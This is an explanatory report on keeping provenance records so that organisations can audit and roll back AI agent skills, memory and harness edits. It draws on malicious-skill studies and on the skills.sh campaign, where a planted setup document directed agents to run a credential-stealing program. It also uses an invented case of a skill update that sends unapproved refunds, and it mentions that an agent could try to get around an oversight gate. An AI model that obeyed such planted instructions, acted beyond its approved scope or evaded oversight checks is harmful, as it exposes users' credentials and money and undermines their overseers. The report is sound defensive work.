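# Provenance records for auditing and rolling back installed AI agent capabilities

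## What is an installed capability, and why does it need a record?

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks. The model alone only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies it with context and tools, enforces permissions and keeps logs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop in which the model receives an observation, reasons about it and chooses an action, such as a database query, and the result becomes the next observation.

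An installed capability is a persistent change to such a system that can alter its later behaviour. A request typed into a chat does not count, since its effect ordinarily ends with the chat. The usual kinds are these:

- A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published format, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which holds a short block of metadata followed by the instructions.
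- A tool server is a program that offers the agent operations to call, such as looking up an order. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that gives agents a uniform way to find and call tools from different providers.
- A plugin is a package that extends an agent product, and it can carry skills along with other extensions.
- A memory entry is a note that the harness keeps from one session and supplies to the model in a later one.
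- An instruction file is a text, such as the AGENTS.md file in a code repository, that the harness loads in every run.
- An adapter is a small set of additional numerical weights that changes how the model itself responds.

These categories overlap in practice. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, supplies AGENTS.md files through its skill mechanism, and that an extension of MCP can deliver skills. An organisation that logged every new skill but no edits to instruction files would therefore miss changes of much the same kind. The large risk studies described below all concern skills, because researchers can collect tens of thousands of them from public registries.

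### The stored file, its use in a run, and the behaviour that follows

Xia and colleagues distinguish three things that people tend to conflate when they use the word "skill". The skill artefact is the stored folder, including its instructions, scripts and metadata. Skill-in-use is that artefact's participation in a particular run. Skill-mediated behaviour is the observable actions and outputs, such as tool calls or generated files, that evidence from the run links to that participation.

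Their example is a PDF-handling skill from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The artefact is the folder, which contains SKILL.md, a second document called forms.md and helper scripts. In Anthropic's published walk-through, Claude reads SKILL.md and then forms.md, and this staged loading is the skill-in-use. The two read operations are behaviour that a log can capture. They prove that Claude loaded the files, but not that it carried out the instructions in them.

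An installed artefact can sit on a disk for months without being used. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of the public registry ClawHub, explains that an agent loads the full text of a skill only when it judges the skill's description to be useful for the task. A list of installed skills therefore shows only what was available, so a record of the run is needed to establish what the agent loaded. Even a good run record that ties a skill to an outcome doesn't prove that the outcome would have differed without the skill.

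Run records are also the least developed part of current products. Xia and colleagues mapped eight agent systems against a reference architecture whose four layers cover the supply of skills, their selection for a run, control over actions, and evidence and feedback. Of the 15 responsibilities they rated as only partly realised or not established, 14 were in the evidence and feedback layer.

### What installing a skill does

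To install a skill, a user or command-line tool usually just copies its folder to where the agent looks for skills. The skill then operates inside the agent's existing session, with the files, network connections and credentials the agent already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skill can direct the agent persistently and without a confirmation for each action, even though it gains no new privileges. For example, if a support agent can already access a payment system, adding a folder of text is enough to change what the agent does there.

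To measure how much skills draw on existing access, Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, excluding the most popular and the unused. Half the listings showed evidence that they could run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The share was 31% for network access and 13% for credentials. A language model inferred most of this from reading the files, so the figures describe what a skill might do, not what its author intended.

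The skill format has a field called allowed-tools that resembles a permission but restricts nothing. Skill authors list tools there to pre-approve them, which removes confirmation prompts, and in at least one major agent every unlisted tool remains callable. Of 6,061 listings with readable metadata, only 770 declared anything, and 59% of those declared less than their files could do. When the format appeared, the developer Simon Willison called it "quite heavily under-specified" (Willison, 2025).

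A copied folder does not reliably show who put it there, who decided it should be there, or what it was meant to be used for. Those facts are lost unless a person or a program records them at the time.

### How common faulty and malicious skills are

Published figures run from a fraction of one percent to more than 40%, largely because researchers and scanners count different things.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,132 skills, after filtering, from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. The researchers collected them in December 2025, about two months after skills appeared in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. They scanned the skills' text and scripts for suspicious patterns, then had a language model judge each candidate. They found at least one flagged pattern in 26.1% of the skills. Nearly half of these (12.8% of all skills)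 had only low-severity faults, typically a software dependency with no fixed version. Another 8.1% of all skills had patterns of ambiguous intent, and 5.2% had patterns that the researchers took as strong signs of malice, such as obfuscated code.

On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the pipeline's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the faulty skills. The researchers put the true rate of faulty skills between 23% and 30%. Their 5.2% figure deserves more caution than that range implies, because when they reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear indicators of malicious intent in only 23.

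That team ran flagged skills only in a pilot on 25 skills. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a second team with the same first author ran every skill it suspected (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They took 98,380 skills from the same two registries in January 2026 and used pattern matching to narrow them to 4,287 suspects. They ran each suspect in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and file use. Of these, 762 did something that called for review, and two researchers, working independently, confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. A single actor had produced more than half of the 157.

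The count of 157 may be too low, because each container ran for at most 60 seconds and many suspects contained triggers that never fired in that time. It may also be too high. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 157 to determine whether each had been designed to compromise the user. They confirmed 95, judged 34 benign, and classed the other 28 as risky or of uncertain intent. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 manually confirmed malicious skills, found across all seven registries searched.

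Confirmed malice is rare and poor practice is common, but automated scanners do not distinguish them well. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that marketplace scanners flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of the skills they examined. Of 27,111 skills checked by five scanners, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, and all five flagged 33. When the team compared 2,887 flagged skills with the software projects around them, only 15 still looked suspicious.

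Because real attacks are rare, even a good scanner can raise far more false alarms than true ones. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best detector now in use on a public hub missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of benign ones. At those rates, in a registry of 100,000 skills of which 160 were malicious, it would catch about 152 of the malicious skills and raise nearly 17,800 false alarms. Somebody has to decide which alarms to overrule, and an investigator will later want to know who overruled them and why.

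### The skills.sh campaign

A scan also describes a skill only as it was on the day of the scan. In July 2026 an attacker exploited this on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. The registry indexes outside repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub and downloads skills from there. It does not host them itself, as Holzbauer and colleagues had noted earlier in the year, so whoever controls a repository can change what an existing listing delivers.

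*Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by the Zenity Labs researchers who found the campaign, describes how it unfolded. On July 2 the attacker set up a look-alike of the GitHub organisation behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and cloned its whole repository. By July 5 the cloned skills had appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals, and one of them showed 2,264 installs. On July 11 the attacker added a setup document in seven places in the repository. The document directed agents to download and run a program that collected access keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The main skill files still described legitimate work, and an agent would open the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that same day.

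*Context Matters* cleared nearly all of the flagged cases by comparing each skill with its surrounding project, but that method would have been a weak defence here because the attacker had copied an entire genuine project. The registry did not catch the change quickly either, and the skills stayed up for three weeks. The same attacker also placed two harmful packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, where defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Zenity Labs found the skills on August 1, and Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of its report.

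By then the family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs. The figure is the sum of the install counters of several skills, many of which shared a repository and referred to one another, so it is not a count of users. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the campaign harmed.

Taking down the listings did not remove the copies that users had already made. Zenity Labs warns that the instructions may remain in other repositories and on users' machines, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that people who installed the skills must remove them by hand.

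In August, the owner of such a machine would have struggled to tell whether their copy of the skill was harmful. A copy from July 8 held clean skill documents, while a copy from July 12 could hold the harmful one, under the same name and from the same listing. Zenity Labs advises owners to treat the agent and its host as compromised if the malicious program executed. If the skill was merely present, it advises them to investigate the exposure and replace every accessible credential unless they can rule out that the program ran. An owner with a dated note of the version and a log of the agent's runs could tell these cases apart, but an owner without them had to assume that the program had run.

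### An invented example: refund-helper

The same need arises when nobody is malicious. Suppose a company approves a skill named refund-helper, version 1.4, for one support team to draft refunds of up to $100. Version 1.5 sends refunds as well as drafting them. Over the week it runs, version 1.5 sends 40 refunds and writes 12 memory entries, and the agent builds another skill from its runs. The folder holding version 1.5 is the artefact, the set of runs that loaded it is its participation, and the 40 refunds it sent are behaviour.

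A provenance record is the information that the company retains so that someone can later answer four questions about such a change.

What evidence did the company have for installing it? Tests of version 1.4 may have shown that it drafted refunds well, but they could not have covered sending refunds, which version 1.4 did not do.

The record should show who approved the capability and for what use. Someone approved drafting by one team, up to a limit, but if version 1.5 arrived as an automatic update, it may have had no approver.

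The investigator needs to find every copy of the capability. The support team's agent has one, and other teams may have made their own. The investigator also needs to know which version each run loaded, because a person may have issued a refund the week before using a draft that version 1.4 wrote.

Restoring version 1.4 stops the skill from sending more refunds, but it does not recover money from customers who were not owed it. It also leaves the 12 memory entries and the further skill in place. The agent may keep using these as though version 1.5 were still installed.

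## What should the record contain?

A provenance record needs enough fields to answer all the questions about refund-helper, which concern evidence, approval, copies and reversal. The table below lists eleven fields. If any of them is missing, some step of an audit or a rollback fails.

| Field | What it holds | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and digest | Name, version and a short value computed from the files | Nobody can confirm that the copy on disk is the one that someone approved. |
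| Origin and parent versions | Publisher, source, date of arrival, and the version or versions it came from | An investigator cannot tell whose change altered the agent's behaviour, or which version to go back to. |
| Source evidence | Links to the tests and run traces behind the decision | An auditor cannot judge whether the decision was reasonable when the company made it. |
| Approver and approval scope | Who decided, when, and for which version, actions, users, places and period | Nobody can separate permitted actions from unauthorised ones. |
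| Installation locations | Every folder, machine, shared image and backup that holds a copy | Removal misses copies, and a restored backup brings the capability back. |
| Dependencies | The packages, tool servers and model version it relies on, and anything that relies on it | The restored version fails to run, or removal breaks another skill. |
| Permissions | The tools, credentials and network access within its reach | An investigator cannot put a limit on the possible damage or list the credentials to replace. |
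| Saved prior state | A copy of the files, settings and memory from just before the change | There is nothing to restore. |
| Reversal steps | The steps in order, and who has the rights to take each one | Staff have to work out the rollback during the incident, and may lack the access to finish it. |
| Descendants and outside effects | Memory entries, summaries and skills that came from its runs, and actions such as payments | The agent keeps using what remains, and nobody knows which payments to review. |
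| Current status | Proposed, active, suspended or removed, with dates | Someone reinstalls a withdrawn version, or takes a half-finished rollback for a complete one. |

A team that keeps its skills in version control, software that stores every past version of a file, already has part of this record. It can see who edited a file and when. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time, explains that this is not enough because version control does not show which run, test or deployment result justified accepting the new version.

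The permissions field should describe what the agent could actually do rather than what the author declared. Pandey and colleagues found that these declarations often understate what the files can do.

The company has to save the prior state before an update, because afterwards it no longer exists. When an agent acts, the company also has to record which capability was behind the action. If the log entry for a refund does not include the skill's version, staff can later only guess the version from the dates.

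The record should distinguish "none" from "unknown". In the approver field, "none" means that someone looked and found no approval, while a blank may mean that nobody looked. It also helps to note how each value was obtained, for example whether software logged it at the time or a person reconstructed it later.

### Linking the fields with W3C PROV

A list of fields describes one capability, but an investigator also needs to follow the connections between capabilities, approvals and actions. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, issued PROV, a general model for this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on PROV for its graph of what happens in an agent's run.

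PROV has three kinds of element. An entity is a thing, such as a file, an approval or a payment. An activity is something that happens over a period, such as a review or a run. An agent is a person, an organisation or a program responsible for an activity. This is broader than "AI agent", so the term used here is "responsible party". Relations connect the elements. An activity uses some entities and generates others, one entity derives from another, and a responsible party carries out an activity.

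The invented history of refund-helper looks like this as a set of PROV-style statements:

- The support manager carried out a review, which used version 1.4 and its test results and generated an approval.
- Version 1.5 derives from version 1.4.
- The automatic updater carried out an update, which used version 1.5 and generated the installed copy on the support team's agent.
- The support team's AI agent carried out a week of runs, which used the installed copy and generated 40 refunds and 12 memory entries.
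- The same AI agent carried out a skill-building step, which used the logs of those runs and generated one further skill.

An investigator can trace a refund back to the run, the installed copy, the update and version 1.5. The only approval linked to version 1.5 is that of its parent, version 1.4. A new version does not inherit its parent's approval, so no approval covers the refund. The investigator can also trace forward from the installed copy to list what a rollback has to deal with: the 40 refunds, the 12 memory entries, the additional skill, and anything that later runs produced by using them.

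The graph needs additions to serve as a full record. The $100 limit and the reversal steps are not relations, so the company has to store them as properties of the approval and of the installed copy. The links also need labels that separate influence from justification, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a false memory entry can cause an action without justifying it. Suppose one of the 12 entries contains the false claim that refunds under $100 need no review. A later run that reads the entry will have a link to it, but an auditor should not treat that link as justification for paying a refund.

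### What published proposals include

Li lists eight things that an organisation would need in order to govern changing skills. Six are controls:

- a scanner that checks skills before admission
- a monitor for misleading descriptions in registries
- a check on whether a skill suits the current request
- limits on what a running skill can reach
- a release gate for company policy and specialist fields
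- market rules on matters such as ownership and takedown.

The remaining two are records. One is a package manifest, which declares dependencies, permissions, bundled models, network endpoints and allowed tools. The other is a log of five types of operation on the library. ADD inserts a skill, REFINE edits a skill's content without changing how other software calls it, MERGE combines skills, SPLIT divides one into components, and PRUNE removes or quarantines one.

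Li defines ten operations elsewhere in the survey, and refund-helper shows why a log should cover all of them. Version 1.5 added a new kind of action, which fits REWRITE (a change to the body and possibly the interface) better than REFINE. The skill the agent built from its runs is a case of DISTILL, which turns records of past runs into a skill. In a log limited to the five operations, it would probably appear as ADD, and its connection to version 1.5 would be lost. RERANK is easy to overlook because it changes how readily the agent picks a skill without altering the skill's content, so comparing skill digests would not reveal it.

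Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, propose a "semantic SBOM". An SBOM (software bill of materials) lists the components of a piece of software. Theirs would state a skill's subject area, the models it works with and the tools it can call, and the platform would enforce the list when it loads the skill. That would improve on the allowed-tools field in current skills, which restricts nothing. They rate the skills registry that the SBOM belongs to as "Open", meaning its exact rules are still undefined.

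Enforcing the declared tool list at load time would have stopped refund-helper 1.5 only if the update had kept the old list. If the publisher had added the sending tool to the list, the skill would have loaded as declared. The company would still have to compare the declared tools with the ones it had approved, so it has to keep its record of the approved scope outside the package.

*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026) describes Skillware, a framework that packages each skill as a manifest, code, instructions, automated tests and display information. The tests are useful because the buyer can rerun them. But a publisher cannot know in advance who will approve the skill at a particular company or where staff will install it.

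Existing memory software already stores some provenance. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source system that keeps four provenance fields with every entry: the agent that created it, the interface through which it arrived, the agent's trust score at the time, and a dated list of all modifications. An investigator could use these fields to retrieve everything the support team's agent wrote, but not to isolate the 12 entries from refund-helper 1.5, because none of them records the skill and version in use. Filtering by date would find the entries from the right week, but would also include any from unrelated work the agent did that week.

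### Five rules for a usable record

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, start from the rules that the record has to make enforceable. Their survey covers 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on what they have kept from earlier sessions. They model each kept item as a record with eight parts:

- the content
- the authority that allows it to influence action
- the users, tools, times and groups it applies to
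- how it may change
- its sources and transformations
- a link to the decisions and effects it influenced
- its type, such as evidence, preference, policy or skill
- a timestamp.

Most memory systems, they observe, represent only the content explicitly.

They then set out five invariants, which are properties that every operation on the system should preserve.

- Authority monotonicity means that an item may influence an action only while a current approval covers it, and that the approval may narrow over time but never silently widen. This needs the approver, approval scope, permissions and current status. Refund-helper 1.5 broke the rule with the first refund it sent.
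- Scope non-expansion means that no operation may silently widen who or what an item applies to. This needs the approval scope and the installation locations, and each descendant has to carry its own scope. If the agent summarised the support team's 12 memory entries into a note for the whole company, it would break this rule.
- Deletion propagation means that deleting an item must also reach its summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and other derived copies. This needs the descendants, locations and current status.
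- Provenance preservation means that an operation may compress an item's content but must keep enough of its history for someone to verify, attribute and later revise it. This needs the origin, parent versions and source evidence, carried over into every summary.
- Rollback traceability means that every action carries a link back to the items that justified it. This needs the identity, digest and outside effects. The saved prior state and reversal steps then allow staff to act on what they find.

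For rollback traceability, the harness has to write the link when the agent acts, and somebody has to separately build the process that uses it later. Nobody can use the links without that process, and the process needs them to find the 40 refunds reliably.

### A complete record for refund-helper 1.5

This record, including its dates and reference numbers, is invented. It describes the situation on the morning of 14 September 2026, after the support manager noticed the refunds and suspended the skill.

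| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and digest | refund-helper, version 1.5; digest begins 7c1e |
| Origin and parent versions | Publisher's repository; the automatic updater fetched it on 7 September at 02:10; replaced version 1.4 (digest begins a94b) |
| Source evidence | None for version 1.5. The tests on file cover drafting by version 1.4. |
| Approver and approval scope | None for version 1.5. The support manager approved version 1.4 on 3 August for the support team, to draft refunds of up to $100. |
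| Installation locations | Skills folder of the support team's agent; nightly backups of that machine from 7 to 13 September |
| Dependencies | Payment tool server 2.3; language model release of 1 August; no other skill calls it |
| Permissions | Read orders, create refund drafts, send refunds. The agent's payment credential already allowed sending before the update. |
| Saved prior state | Folder of version 1.4; copy of the agent's memory and skill list from 6 September at 23:00 |
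| Reversal steps | 1. Turn off automatic updates. 2. Restore version 1.4 and check its digest. 3. Suspend the 12 memory entries and the derived skill. 4. Remove the right to send from the payment credential. 5. Compare the 40 refunds with their orders and seek repayment where the customer was not owed one. The support manager can take steps 1 to 3, and finance takes steps 4 and 5. |
| Descendants and outside effects | Memory entries M-201 to M-212; one skill that the agent built on 11 September, which has its own record; refunds R-501 to R-540 |
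| Current status | Suspended on 14 September at 09:00; steps 1 to 3 complete, steps 4 and 5 open |

The two "None" entries show that the company never decided to let the skill send money. The permissions entry shows that the agent could have sent refunds all along, but version 1.4 contained no instruction to do so. Restoring the old version without step 4 would leave that permission in place for the next update to use. Anyone who restores the machine from one of the backups will reinstall version 1.5.

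Software could have written much of this record automatically, but a person had to decide the approval scope and the reversal steps when the company first installed the skill.

### Storage, privacy and labour

Text records take up little space. Bhardwaj measured 13.6 MB for 10,000 memory entries, or about 1.4 KB each. At that rate, 1,000 new records a day would take up roughly half a gigabyte a year. The entries were synthetic and Bhardwaj was testing his own system, but text records would still be small if the true figure were several times higher. Saved prior states and run logs take up more space because they hold whole folders, memory databases and conversations.

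This gives designers a reason to delete records early. SuperLocalMemory's event log keeps individual events for at most 30 days and only aggregate statistics after that. Someone who looked promptly could still find a week-long fault like refund-helper's in such a log, but if a customer complained two months later, the individual events would be gone.

Privacy is a reason to keep some details out of the record. Run logs and memory entries can contain customers' names, orders and complaints, and a person may ask the company to erase them. Ding and colleagues note that an append-only history protects the record from tampering but also makes it hard to truly delete anything, and that the works they surveyed have not resolved this conflict. A partial remedy is to replace personal details with reference numbers, as the refund-helper record does. SuperLocalMemory similarly keeps its data on users'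 behaviour in a separate database, so that one command can erase it without touching the stored memories. A reference number still leads to a customer for as long as the payment system holds the account.

Labour is likely to be the largest cost, and it has the least data. Li says the field still lacks costed designs, and discusses audited libraries that change 100 to 1,000 times a day. If a person spent ten minutes on each record, 100 changes a day would take about 17 hours. At that pace, software has to fill in the digests, dates, locations and links to runs, and people can attend only to changes that alter what the agent may do. Li proposes an experiment at 1,000 edits a day comparing three methods: undoing operations from a log, cryptographic links from each skill to the run that justified it, and plain snapshots.

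### Which fields have evidence behind them

Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates a complete provenance chain, so the evidence is about individual fields of the record and is mostly indirect.

Testing before admission has the best support. In an experiment Li reports on CoEvoSkills, a system that writes its own skills, removing the component that checks new skills cut the pass rate on a set of tasks from 71.1% to 41.1%. This is a strong reason to produce source evidence, but the experiment did not measure the benefit of keeping that evidence afterwards.

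At least one system already uses parent versions and saved states. PSN, which restructures its own skills, reverts a tentative change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%, so it has to keep the earlier version. One reason to record the model version is a finding, cited by Steinder and Franke, that a mismatch between skill and model alone reduced task performance by 15%.

In Bhardwaj's simulations, recording who wrote each memory entry helped distinguish honest agents from a dishonest one. Nine honest agents and one that planted false entries each performed 200 operations. The honest agents ended with an average trust score of 0.946, and the dishonest one with 0.048. Computing these scores requires attributing every entry to its author. The test did not measure whether anyone could find and remove the false entries.

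Incidents such as the skills.sh campaign support recording dated versions and known locations. The support for recording approval scope, reversal steps, descendants and current status is mainly argument. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works, of which 72 address authority and 27 expose any rollback mechanism. Those 27 include systems that only revert a stored fact, which is far easier than recovering a payment. Ding and colleagues found no work that scored the rollback of a tool's outside effects after the authority behind them had lapsed, and refund-helper's owner would need something close to that kind of rollback.

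The argument is still good without an experiment, because a company cannot recover a payment it cannot identify. Studies still need to test whether staff keep these fields accurate over months of routine updates, and how much time an accurate record saves in an investigation.

### A minimum record for a small team

A team of five people with a dozen skills will not maintain eleven fields for each. It can put its skills in version control, which provides the digest, the parent version and a saved copy of the old files at almost no effort, and add a short note whenever it installs or updates something. For refund-helper 1.4 the note might read:

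> refund-helper 1.4 came from the publisher's repository on 3 August. The support manager approved it for the support team to use in drafting refunds of up to $100. It must not send them. It is installed only on the support agent, and automatic updates are off. The support manager can undo the installation by deleting the folder, then reviewing memory entries and skills from any run that loaded refund-helper.

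The team should also have the agent log the name and version of every skill it loads, and the reference number of anything it sends, pays or deletes. Otherwise, no one can follow the instruction to review entries "from any run that loaded it".

This version omits dependencies, a full list of permissions and a copy of the agent's memory. A team can accept those gaps for a skill that formats reports, where the worst outcome is an afternoon of repairs. Steinder and Franke divide tool calls into reversible, compensable and irreversible. Based on that division, it is reasonable to move to the full record when a skill can trigger a call that the team could not simply undo. Sending a refund is such a call and drafting one is not, so the team needed the full record once version 1.5 arrived.

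## What evidence should support an installation?

The source evidence entry for refund-helper 1.5 reads "None". To fill it, the company would have needed evidence that the files came from a publisher it trusts, that the skill improves the support team's work, and that it is safe enough for the job. Each claim needs its own evidence because a trustworthy publisher can release a bad skill, and a skill that speeds up refunds can also pay the wrong people.

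### Origin, benefit and safety

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes how the company checks skills before releasing them for business use. A scanner first looks for risky behaviour in the files and can reject a skill outright. Agents then attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox with and without the skill, and the difference in scores measures the skill's contribution. Finally, a signature on the folder lets customers confirm that the files are the ones reviewers examined. The pipeline also searches the catalogue for duplicates and includes a card on which the author states the skill's owner, purpose and known risks.

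Security scans, benchmarks and signatures are the three main checks, and none can replace another. NVIDIA points out that a skill can pass every security check and still make an agent worse. A skill with a good benchmark score may also contain a script that reads passwords. A valid signature proves only that nobody has altered the skill since it was signed, so a useless skill can have one too. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that malicious skills can also evade install-time scanners.

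Refund-helper 1.5 could plausibly pass all three checks. The publisher did make it, a scanner would find ordinary calls to a payment tool, and a benchmark might show that customers got their money sooner. Reviewers at NVIDIA also have to ask whether a skill's permissions go beyond what it needs, but only the company installing the skill can say whether its support team needs to send money.

Whether an installed capability helps also depends on the model. In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a library of 10,000 curated public skills and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The library raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 51.7% to 55.7%, but lowered the stronger GPT-5.5's from 79.8% to 78.1% overall and from 72.1% to 62.1% on the 30 hardest tasks. This is another reason to record the model version, and a company that changes its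 model should expect to repeat the test.

### Which runs may justify a change

Some agents write and edit their own skills, so a run can lead to a permanent change that no publisher or reviewer has checked. Several research systems now require evidence before such a change takes effect.

SkillsVote, the system that Liu, Yang and colleagues built, starts by splitting each run into subtasks. A subtask has one objective, one main signal of success and at most one associated skill. The system labels each subtask with its outcome and the main cause of that outcome, which might be the skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment. It then applies three rules:

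- Admissibility: only a subtask that succeeded and contains a reusable discovery can trigger a change. Failed and uncertain subtasks stay on file for diagnosis, but they cannot authorise an edit.
- Aggregation: the system merges subtasks that support the same lesson into one proposed change, so that repeated observations strengthen it instead of producing duplicates.
- Routing: if the lesson extends a skill that actually shaped the work, the system makes the smallest justified edit to that skill. If the lesson falls outside every existing skill, it creates a new one. If the evidence is weak or redundant, it does nothing.

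Starting from an empty library, SkillsVote raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 2.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 1.1 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.9 for GPT-5.5. The gains on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code-repair tasks, were 1.2 to 2.7 points. A simpler method that turned completed runs into skills without these rules matched SkillsVote on GPT-5.2, but lowered the other two models' success on Terminal-Bench by 4.1 and 1.0 points. That favours filtering, although the methods also differ in other ways. With SkillsVote, GPT-5.2's success on the hardest tasks fell from 40.7% to 34.0%, even though its average rose.

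The admissibility rule depends on what counts as success. In the refund-helper example, the payment server would have returned a confirmation for each of the 40 refunds. If a confirmation counts as success, the runs behind all 40 qualify as evidence, and so does the skill the agent built from them. A later check that the customer was owed the money would be a better signal.

In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026) describe a system that creates a skill for a task only after five observations of that task. Its agent operates desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP. The agent repeats a fixed set of tasks in rounds, and its skill library can change only between rounds. The system saves each accepted change as a separate commit in version control, along with the task that prompted it. It also logs each rejected proposal in its original form, with the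 reason for the rejection.

Over the rounds in which skills were available, the agent scored 5.7 to 18.6 points higher in four programs than a copy without skills. Each figure comes from a single run, and some of the differences existed before the agent had any skills. In the word processor, it was already 9.1 points ahead of the copy while both skill libraries were empty, so little of its later 11.8-point lead can be credited to skills. In GIMP, Hu and colleagues found skills that the system edited repeatedly without ever recovering the task that had prompted them. Five observations of one task are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they may all share the same peculiarity.

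### Matching the evidence to the installed version

The only tests on file for refund-helper covered version 1.4. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules would have exposed the mismatch with the installed version. The system lets an agent revise its tools, skills and other components during a task, and it archives every version.

When a task calls for a verified improvement, the agent first records how the existing component performs. It then registers the new version, and the system checks that it loads and has the right structure. The new version may become active at this point, before the agent has tested it. After testing, the agent submits a report that names the exact version and links each test case to a call that actually ran. The system accepts a decision to keep the new version only if every case passed and the tested version is the one now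 active. Versions that fail remain in the history.

The test has to check the running component, as one of the case studies shows. An agent revised a specialist agent's instructions, but the specialist's behaviour did not reflect the change when it ran. The agent rolled that version back and later kept a corrected one. Comparing files on disk would not have revealed the problem, because the new text was there.

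The system checks that the evidence exists and belongs to the right version, but it cannot assess the quality of the tests. The same agent usually proposes the change, chooses the tests and judges the result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unfair baseline or a poorly chosen test case can pass these checks.

The totals in their headline result also don't show whether revision caused new failures. With revision enabled, the system solved 600 of 731 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro (82.08%), against 578 (79.07%) without it. The team reported these totals from a run on a separate machine, and the results for individual tasks were not available for the analysis. The net gain of 22 could mean 22 new successes and no new failures, or 100 new successes and 78 new failures. A company deciding on an update needs to know which, so its record should include the result for each task.

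### Testing for damage as well as benefit

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, measured how often a fix breaks something else. When their software detects that an agent's performance has stalled or dropped, the agent writes a rule to correct the problem. A separate program, which the agent's tools cannot reach, decides whether the rule becomes permanent.

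That program's preferred test is a replay. With the new rule in force, it reruns up to three past sessions that contained the failure and up to two "protected" sessions, in which something had gone well. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as task completion and correct use of tools. The rule passes if it raises the target score by at least 0.05 in one failed session and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more. A rule that completely fixes its target still fails if it causes such a drop in a protected session.

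The replay test rejected 383 rules. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed their target but damaged protected behaviour, and the other 172 did not fix anything. A test that checked only the original problem would have accepted all 211, which make up about a quarter of all the rules the replay test accepted or rejected. The true share of harmful rules may be higher, because two protected sessions cover very little of what an agent does.

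When an environment cannot replay a session, the program uses a forward trial instead. It monitors the next three sessions and accepts the rule if the failure stops or becomes less frequent. This evidence is much weaker than replay, because the three sessions may simply be easier and the trial has no protected sessions to reveal damage elsewhere. If there is no history, the program counts the failure as having occurred every time, which makes improvement easy to show. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the program rejected no rules.

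Agents with the full system scored higher than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was distinguishable from chance in only two. Tayebati and colleagues did not test the same agent with every rule accepted immediately, so their results do not isolate the value of the gate. They also assume that the agent does not try to get around the gate. The full system cost 1.72 times as much as the unmodified agent, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

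For refund-helper, protected sessions would be ordinary requests that version 1.4 handled correctly, including some it was right to refuse. Replaying them on version 1.5 with a dummy payment server would test the update without risking money. This test would still miss harm that builds up over many edits.

### Recording a prediction before the test

A test is more informative when someone writes down the expected result beforehand. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to every edit of a coding agent's harness. One agent edits the harness and another works inside it, and both use the same fixed model, GPT-5.4.

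The harness consists of seven kinds of component, each stored as files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), skills, settings for sub-agents, and long-term memory. Every edit is its own commit, so the software can revert it separately. The starting harness has a single tool, for running shell commands, so that later gains cannot come from earlier tuning. From the second round on, each round has five steps:

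1. The coding agent attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 twice.
2. The software compares the results with the predictions attached to the last round's edits, and reverts edits that the results do not support.
3. A debugging agent reads the run logs and reports why each task failed or succeeded.
4. The editing agent reads these reports and changes the harness.
5. For each change, the editing agent writes an entry in a manifest. The entry lists the files, the failure it addresses, the tasks it should fix, the tasks it may break, and the reason for choosing that kind of component.

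The editing agent can write only to the harness folder, so it can't raise the score by changing the model settings, the run logs or the program that marks the tasks.

One series of edits aimed to stop the coding agent from deleting files it needed to keep. In a task called path-tracing, the agent rendered the required image, checked it, and then deleted it while cleaning up. The editing agent added an instruction against this and a guard in the shell tool that blocked such deletions. In the next round, the coding agent succeeded in both attempts at path-tracing, after failing both in the previous round. The editing agent had predicted the same four fixes for both edits, so the results could not show which edit caused the improvement.

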